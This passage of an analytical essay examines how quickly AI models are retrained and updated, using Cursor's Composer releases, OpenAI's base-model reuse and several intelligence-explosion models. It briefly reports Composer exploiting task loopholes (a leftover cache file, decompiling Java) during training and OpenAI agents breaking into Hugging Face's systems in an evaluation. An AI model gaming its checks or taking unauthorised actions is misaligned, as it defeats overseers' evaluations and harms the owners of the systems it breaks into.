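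| Developer of the method | Model | Earlier time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, February | Kimi K2 | — | about 20 seconds |
| LMSYS, April | Kimi K2 | 53 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Prime Intellect, August | GLM-5.2 | 86.1 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

The three set-ups differ in hardware and number of chips, so the table is not a fair comparison. Prime Intellect also calculated that transferring GLM-5.2's weights would take at least one second. The weights take up 1,600 gigabytes, so the 32 chips each had to receive 50 gigabytes, over a network link that carried 50 gigabytes a second.

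The real transfer took longer partly because each chip received about 2.2 times the estimated amount of data, and partly because pausing the model took time. Chips that share a model have to stop together, and they originally checked whether all of them were ready only once every 32 rounds of work. When Prime Intellect made them check every round, the time fell from 9.3 seconds to 3.9.

Updating the model was harder for Cursor, because the chips that generated attempts for Composer 2 were in several clusters across the United States and Europe. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the training cluster sent only the difference between the old and new weights. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that the difference compressed to a few gigabytes, while the full model takes up about a terabyte. Dzhulgakov gives a more cautious figure of about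 a twentieth of the full size, which would be 50 gigabytes. He says the transfer usually took less than a minute, and the receiving chips paused for about 30 seconds.

A simulated session takes five to ten minutes or longer, and a training step takes about as long. A four-second copy is about 1% of a five-minute step. Copying used to take up a larger share of each step. Prime Intellect had brought its training steps below five minutes while each copy still took 60 to 90 seconds.

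Cursor tests each candidate model on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' sessions. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests. Testing will also take longer as tasks grow, because the agent has to finish a task before the test can end. During simulated training, Cursor can test a checkpoint on separate chips while the run continues, but it has to wait for the result before releasing the model.

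Swapping in the new weights to release an update takes little time. Since computing and copying are also quick, gathering feedback and testing probably take up most of the five hours, though Cursor has not published a breakdown.

### Several releases from one base

Like small updates to a deployed model, the large improvements that developers release under a new name may not need new pretraining. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of progress.

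If this is true, it is strong evidence against reading (b), that any large gain in general ability takes months of training, because GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics, programming and much else. But Kourabi and Patel give no source for the shared base, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Epoch AI thought o3 might have had a different base.

A model with "the same base" as an earlier one can also have had a lot of further pretraining. Kourabi and Patel say that when an OpenAI model has knowledge of more recent events, the company has continued to train the old base on new text. They expect OpenAI to use 5 to 10 trillion tokens for this stage, compared with the trillion that Meta used for a recent model. That would be a third to two-thirds as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and training on them at V3's pace would take 18 to 36 days. Reusing an old base could therefore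 save OpenAI only part of the time that pretraining takes.

Reusing an older base model may not have been OpenAI's preferred strategy. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI had problems with pretraining, which it has since fixed, and that Anthropic, xAI and Google meanwhile made significant gains from larger pretraining runs. They estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. OpenAI kept up with these competitors using an older base model, which suggests that post-training can substitute for new pretraining for a while.

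The evidence from Cursor is better documented. Robinson (2025), in *Building Cursor Composer*, dates the launch of Composer 1 to 29 October 2025. Composer 1.5 followed in February on the same base, with far more reinforcement learning. Cursor then switched to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2, which came out in March according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the next model started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Handy AI's *Model Drop* gives its release date, 18 May, and its scores:

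| Model | Base | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | not disclosed | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | same as Composer 1 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | — | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% (newer version of the test) | 79.8% | 69.3% |

Scores on the two public tests rose by a further 6 to 9 points with both bases. The gain from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 is less certain. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which is higher than Cursor measured and would leave Composer 2 less than a point ahead. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still leads by 11 points using Moonshot's figure. All of these tests concern programming, so they don't show whether repeated updates would improve a general model as much.

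Besides reinforcement learning, Composer 2 went through continued pretraining that Cassano describes as "almost sort of pre-training scale". To test whether continued pretraining helped, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also earned higher rewards by the end of it.

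As reinforcement learning continued, Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. Cursor takes this as a sign that training widened the range of problems the model could solve, whereas Yue and colleagues had reported a narrowing in the models they tested. Composer 2 may have had more unused ability for reinforcement learning to bring out than those models, because it had just learned from a large amount of new code.

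### Keeping an old base improving

During training, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its tasks, which left it little to learn from them. So Cursor selected harder tasks and created new ones, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, Composer has to write it again, and the program's existing tests check the result.

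Some of the new tasks had loopholes. In one, Composer found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled a Java program to recover the code it was supposed to write. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents, but such checks add to the work behind each update.

Cursor also got more information out of each attempt. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which of several hundred commands was a mistake. For selected mistakes, Cursor inserted a short hint into the text just before the error, such as a reminder of which tools were available. It then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities the same model had produced with the hint. This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher, so it doesn't need a stronger model,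 but it can only teach behaviour that a hint is enough to produce.

Cursor did not expect the old base to be enough in the long run. While improving Composer 2.5 on it, the company was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, using ten times as much total compute. In its summary of a Cursor talk, the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) attributes the decision to train the new model to weaknesses that remained in Composer 2.5's behaviour. According to Cassano, Cursor had started with other developers' bases because building up from pretraining would have taken too long to give users anything useful.

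The first joint model came out soon afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, expected the launch on 8 July, seven weeks after Composer 2.5. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* identifies the model as Grok 4.5 and reports that the companies began working together on training in April. If Grok 4.5 was the model that Cursor was training from scratch in May, the whole project may have taken about three months, though SpaceXAI could have started pretraining earlier. The companies had released Grok 4.6 by the time the purchase was complete. It builds on Grok 4.5, so they too seem to have gone back to improving an existing model.

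OpenAI has returned to larger runs as well. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The article does not separate pretraining from later stages, but the scale makes it unlikely that OpenAI was still building on GPT-4o.

### How long frontier reinforcement learning runs last

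No leading developer seems to have published the length of a reinforcement learning run for a 2026 model. OpenAI came closest in August, when it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation in July. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing.

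OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August. It had held back such runs for "future versions of Astra". Astra came out six days later, so OpenAI was already preparing its next round of reinforcement learning before the model reached users. This fits the pattern of several releases from one base, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the future versions will involve new pretraining.

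The dates give the length of the pause but not of the training run, which can only be estimated roughly from other models. The published runs lasted between 3 and 21 days, and Grok 4's would have taken about 26 if half of its estimated GPU-hours went to reinforcement learning. At Composer 2's pace of 5 to 15 minutes per step, 1,000 steps take 3.5 to 10 days and 5,000 take 17 to 52. A large run therefore seems most likely to take several weeks, and training on longer tasks could extend it to months because each step must finish before the next begins.

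Each checkpoint in a long training run is usable, so a developer can release a better model partway through and keep training. On the curve that Khatri and colleagues measured for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, half of the gain came in the first 11% of the run.

Testing may delay a frontier release more than training does. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested and strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. It did so because it had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Cursor can release a checkpoint after a few hours of automated tests because a bad one mostly inconveniences programmers, and the company can replace it the same day. A developer is much less able to rely on brief tests and quick replacement if its model could do serious damage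 before anyone noticed. OpenAI has not said how much of its testing it would repeat for a small update to Astra.

### Other models that keep changing

By late 2026, other companies were offering continual updates as a service. In November, Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, had raised $45 million for a platform that retrains open models on feedback from a customer's software. Its clients include NVIDIA and the legal AI company Harvey, which uses it to train models to analyse contracts. The founders compare their approach to recursive self-improvement but say people should stay in control of the training. The article doesn't include measured gains or how often the models change, so Cursor's results remain the best evidence from a model in use.

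The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without any training. The model received its own weights, a set of graded answers to mathematics problems, and a programming workspace without training tools. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. A session took a few hours on one chip.

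This is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than anything Cursor does, because the model decides which of its weights to change. The results are modest, though. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, while another raised it by only half a point, which could have been luck. Each session began from the original weights, so nobody has yet shown that such gains accumulate from one session to the next. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

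The article also describes a blog post by MIT researchers in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from so few changes may mean that the small model could already do the mathematics but presented its answers badly, as Evon did before its reinforcement learning. Even so, a strong model that can find the right weights to change could make some corrections without feedback from thousands of users.

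## Models of AI progress with and without retraining time

AI systems have not yet taken over AI research, so estimates of how much retraining would slow AI progress come from mathematical models with simple rules and assumed parameters. These models help show when retraining time would matter, but their estimates in months are neither measurements nor reliable forecasts.

The most direct analysis of how retraining time affects AI progress is Tom Davidson's March 2025 research note for Forethought. It starts from the point where AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software, which includes algorithms, prompting and everything else except computing power. Better AI systems do this research faster, but each further improvement is harder to find. If the first effect outweighs the second, progress accelerates, which Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion. In one of the note's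 two analyses, retraining makes the acceleration take about 20% longer, and in the other it takes about three times as long.

### Five doublings become six

In the theoretical version, the speed of acceleration depends on *N*, the number of times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. Davidson's rough estimate is 5, but *N* could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

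Retraining adds a second step to each generation. The AI systems first improve the software and then train a new model with it, and the overall pace doubles only when both steps take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the time the first step takes. The developer then uses one more doubling to make training twice as fast instead of improving the model, so *N* rises from 5 to 6.

If the time per doubling keeps shrinking at this rate, the total time is:

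time to the endpoint = time for the first doubling / (1 − 2^(−1/*N*))

In the model, the endpoint is when software efficiency becomes infinite, though in reality progress would reach some other limit first. If the first doubling takes a month, reaching the endpoint takes 7.7 months for *N* = 5 and 9.2 months for *N* = 6, which is the 20% difference. Retraining matters most when progress would otherwise be extremely fast. If *N* were only 1, retraining would raise *N* to 2 and lengthen the total from 2 months to 3.4, or by 70%.

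Davidson assumes for simplicity that the two steps happen one after the other. Researchers can keep improving software while the next model trains, so this assumption probably overstates the delay.

### From 5 months to 16

The spreadsheet version starts with a model that took 10²⁹ FLOP and 100 days to train. The developer devotes half of that computing power to research and half to training the model further. The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to their total effective training, which gives more weight to a FLOP used by a better algorithm. In the version without retraining, a better algorithm raises their productivity immediately. Software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote.

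Retraining causes a long delay because the model has already been trained for 100 days. With half the computing power, one more day initially adds only 0.5% to the total training. As algorithms improve, the total reaches 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200. These figures come from a table in Forethought's note. The text beside the table gives a hundredfold increase by day 200, but the table matches the stated assumptions much better.

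The time to the endpoint, in months, depends on *N* and on the length of the first training run:

| *N* | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 (central case) | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | — |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

A shorter first run helps because the developer can match its total computing sooner, so better algorithms affect the model's ability sooner. If the first run took 30 days, each further day at half the computing power initially adds 1.7% to the total.

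The comparison may understate how much retraining slows progress, because Davidson gives both versions the same initial speed, at which software would double in 35 days. A developer that didn't retrain could use all its computing power for research. If that made research faster, the version without retraining would finish in less than 5 months.

### Why the two versions disagree

The spreadsheet's central case uses an *N* of 3 instead of 5, but this explains little of the difference. By the formula above, raising *N* from 3 to 4 makes the acceleration take 30% longer, far less than the threefold increase in the spreadsheet.

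Davidson attributes the gap to how long training takes when AI systems take over AI research. In the theoretical version, developers have gradually shortened their training runs as software progress sped up, so retraining is already quick. In the spreadsheet, software progress is ten times as fast, but the last training run still took 100 days. The spreadsheet therefore fits a sudden takeover better, while the theoretical version fits a gradual one.

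A developer that expected such fast progress would be unlikely to start a 100-day run. If software efficiency doubled every month and hardware stayed the same, the longest worthwhile run would fall from Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months to about six weeks. The 100-day case is therefore most plausible if the developer doesn't expect the speed-up. The 30-day case is probably closer to what a well-prepared developer would do, although retraining still doubles the time to the endpoint.

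### What fast updates would change

The two spreadsheets are extreme cases, in which either all progress or none of it has to wait for retraining. Davidson tentatively counts fine-tuning among the improvements that don't have to wait, and a short run of reinforcement learning would also qualify. He did not model large gains from post-training, but says they could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

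An update that takes a few days can be treated as instant when modeling AI progress. If software efficiency doubles every month, it improves by about 12% during a five-day update, by 60% during three weeks of reinforcement learning, and tenfold during a 100-day run. A model that gets five-day updates therefore stays close to the best known methods.

It is harder to know how much of the progress these updates can deliver. If half of every doubling reaches the AI researchers through fast updates and the other half requires a newly pretrained model, the researchers become about three times as productive during a 100-day pretraining run. Without fast updates, their ability would not change during the run. If fast updates deliver only a fifth of each doubling, the researchers become 1.6 times as productive.

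These gains also speed up the research itself, but they may not be enough to keep it accelerating. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measure the returns to research by a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If fast updates pass on a share *f* of each doubling, progress accelerates between pretraining runs only if:

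*f* × *r* > 1

Fast updates would have to deliver at least 83% of progress if *r* is 1.2, but only 40% if *r* is 2.5. Below the threshold, research is still faster than it would be without them, but its growth rate falls until the next pretrained model supplies the remaining progress.

The share *f* counts only gains in the ability to do AI research, so an update that improves a model's prose would add almost nothing to it. The share would probably also fall with repeated training on the same base model, because later rounds tend to bring smaller gains.

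### How a delay limits acceleration

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay explicitly. An improvement in AI capability raises research productivity only after a fixed interval, during which the developer builds, tests and deploys a successor. Burtsev assumes half a year. Whether small gains grow from one cycle to the next depends on a quantity similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

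*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the share of that effect that survives the development process, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The delay does not appear in the formula, so faster retraining cannot by itself turn fading gains into growing ones. But the delay does limit how fast they can grow:

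maximum growth rate = ln *R* / delay

If *R* is 1.5, for example, the shortest possible doubling time is about 1.7 times the delay, or ten months for a half-year delay, five months for a three-month delay, and just over eight days for a five-day delay. These are doublings of the extra capability that an initial gain produces, so they can't be compared directly with Davidson's doublings of software.

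Retraining time matters only once research is already very fast. At the slow pace where Burtsev's scenarios begin, removing the half-year delay would make gains grow only about 6% faster if *R* were 1.5. Davidson's two versions show the same pattern, with retraining slowing progress a little when training times shorten as research speeds up, and a lot when research has suddenly become much faster.

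If *R* is 1.5 and all of the feedback in Burtsev's model takes half a year, the shortest doubling time is ten months, but it falls to just under four if half of the feedback is nearly instant. Neither half could sustain growth alone, because each has an *R* of 0.75. If more than two-thirds of the feedback were nearly instant, that part would have an *R* above 1, and the half-year delay would no longer limit the growth rate.

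Fast updates could therefore be important even if most large improvements still needed a new base model. But a developer would gain little by replacing retraining with quick updates that transmit much less of each improvement. In Burtsev's terms, that would shorten the delay but reduce *χ*, and could bring *R* below 1. Burtsev has no direct estimates for any of the three quantities in *R*, so nobody yet knows whether *R* is above or below 1 for real developers.

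### Training each model from scratch

In Davidson's spreadsheet, the developer can apply every better algorithm to the existing model by training it further. Ege Erdil built a variant in which every new model has to be trained from scratch. Forethought's note mentions the variant without giving its results, but we can get some idea of what would change from the numbers in the note.

With half the original computing power and the original algorithms, a new model would need 200 days to match the first model. Davidson expects algorithms to be about four times as efficient after 60 days, which would cut this to 50 days. A run that began on day 60 would reach the first model's original level on day 110. By then, continued training would have brought the first model to more than 2.5 times its original effective training.

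The penalty for starting again shrinks over time. By day 200, the first 100-day run accounts for only a thirteenth of the existing model's effective training, so a developer would lose little by discarding it. The developer would still lose time if it could not add new algorithms to a run already under way.

Erdil's variant is probably more realistic when progress comes mainly from new architectures, and Davidson's when it comes mainly from post-training. Better training data or a better reinforcement learning method can usually improve an existing model, but a new architecture often needs new weights. Liew and Kato found that a model trained from scratch eventually overtook one that reused old weights.

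### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

In an appendix to their August 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden add retraining to a larger simulation, again by replacing *N* with *N* + 1. This makes almost no difference to the results. The chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For at least ten years of progress, the chance is 19% with retraining and 17% without it.

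Rapid progress is slightly more common in the simulations with a delay, which seems odd. This may be because progress slows in many of the simulations, either from the start or as software nears its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training runs then get longer again, which softens the slowdown. Differences of one or two points could also be due to chance, because the simulation draws its parameters at random.

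The simulation is weak evidence that retraining doesn't matter, because it assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The fastest cases therefore require very short runs. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and hold computing constant, so ten years of AI progress in one year would require twenty years of software progress, at the recent pace, in that year. Three-month runs shortened by a factor of twenty would last four or five days.

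It is unclear whether a developer could train a leading model in that time. If training needs a twentieth of the compute, a developer who scales weights and data equally, as is usual, would use about 4.5 times fewer weights and 4.5 times fewer tokens. With batches of the same size, there would be 4.5 times fewer updates to the weights, but each update would have to run 4.5 times as fast to finish training in a twentieth of the time. Smaller models are harder to divide efficiently among many chips. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but only up to a point.

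Some evidence suggests that better algorithms can greatly shorten training for a fixed level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. But GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, so this doesn't show that a leading model could train in a few days.

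Cunningham and colleagues also describe a more serious problem for Davidson's trade between ability and training time. The trade assumes that a better algorithm works equally well in large and small training runs. In that case, capability is proportional to *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute, and a developer can halve *T* whenever *A* doubles. But much of the past progress in algorithms seems to have helped large runs more than small ones. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that:

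capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability is *T*² and better algorithms no longer raise it. Halving the compute would then cut capability to a quarter, so a developer could not use better algorithms to shorten training without losing capability.

However, existing algorithms may favour large training runs because their developers expected to have more computing power each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do. If they found such methods, retraining would also be quicker.

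### Shortages of data and computing for experiments

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it. AI systems would eventually need better training data than human experts can provide. They would also have to master techniques they had invented themselves and that no human had written about. The essay suggests that each step might take 50% longer, but that it would be surprising if these problems more than doubled the total time.

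The essay is about data, but its reasoning helps explain why retraining could be a different kind of obstacle. If successive steps would have taken 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, a proportional delay of 50% makes them 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and progress still doubles in speed at every step. Adding a fixed three months of training to each original step instead gives 11, 7, 5 and 4 months. No later step can take less than three months, so the acceleration eventually stops. Davidson's answer to the retraining problem works only because he assumes training time can shrink too.

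Some data problems could also cause fixed delays. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that recording experts at work might take months before the first attempt at training on the data, and that this attempt would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning environments for leading developers, said that a shortage of human experts limits how quickly the company can make them. Preparing the data for an update might therefore take months, even if the training takes only days. Forethought expects AI systems to take over more of this preparation, and thinks the data would be easiest to produce for AI research, because developers can observe that work directly.

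Experiments would still take time if retraining became instant. When Davidson wrote, leading developers released major new models every one to two years, and training took about three months. If research and training happened in sequence, removing the training time would shorten the release cycle by at most a quarter. Fast updates could also speed up research by freeing chips for experiments. But testing a new pretraining method still requires some pretraining, and the results of small tests do not always hold for larger models.

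Forethought treats algorithms' dependence on scale as a possible compute bottleneck. If algorithmic progress were half as fast without growth in training compute, *r* would also halve. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought considers it very plausible that this could block a software intelligence explosion. Quick updates would not remove the bottleneck, because it would come from the size of training runs rather than their length.

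### A model with no retraining delay

Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation leaves out retraining time, so in their model a better algorithm immediately raises AI capability, which makes research more productive. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

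Cunningham and colleagues put the recent productivity gain at about 9% per point. In a survey by Anthropic in spring 2026, staff reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the staff's figure is probably too high, so the true gain may be even lower.

On these numbers, acceleration would not sustain itself even if every improvement reached the AI researchers instantly. Shorter training could bring benefits sooner, but for acceleration to sustain itself, something else would have to raise the gain per point from 9% to 15%. That gap is not large given how rough the estimates are, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising as AI systems do more of the research.

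They mention fast weight updates only once, as a possible discovery. An AI system that was good only at narrow technical research might find an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates a model's weights while people use the model. Models could then quickly become good at other kinds of work, including parts of AI research that have little training data.
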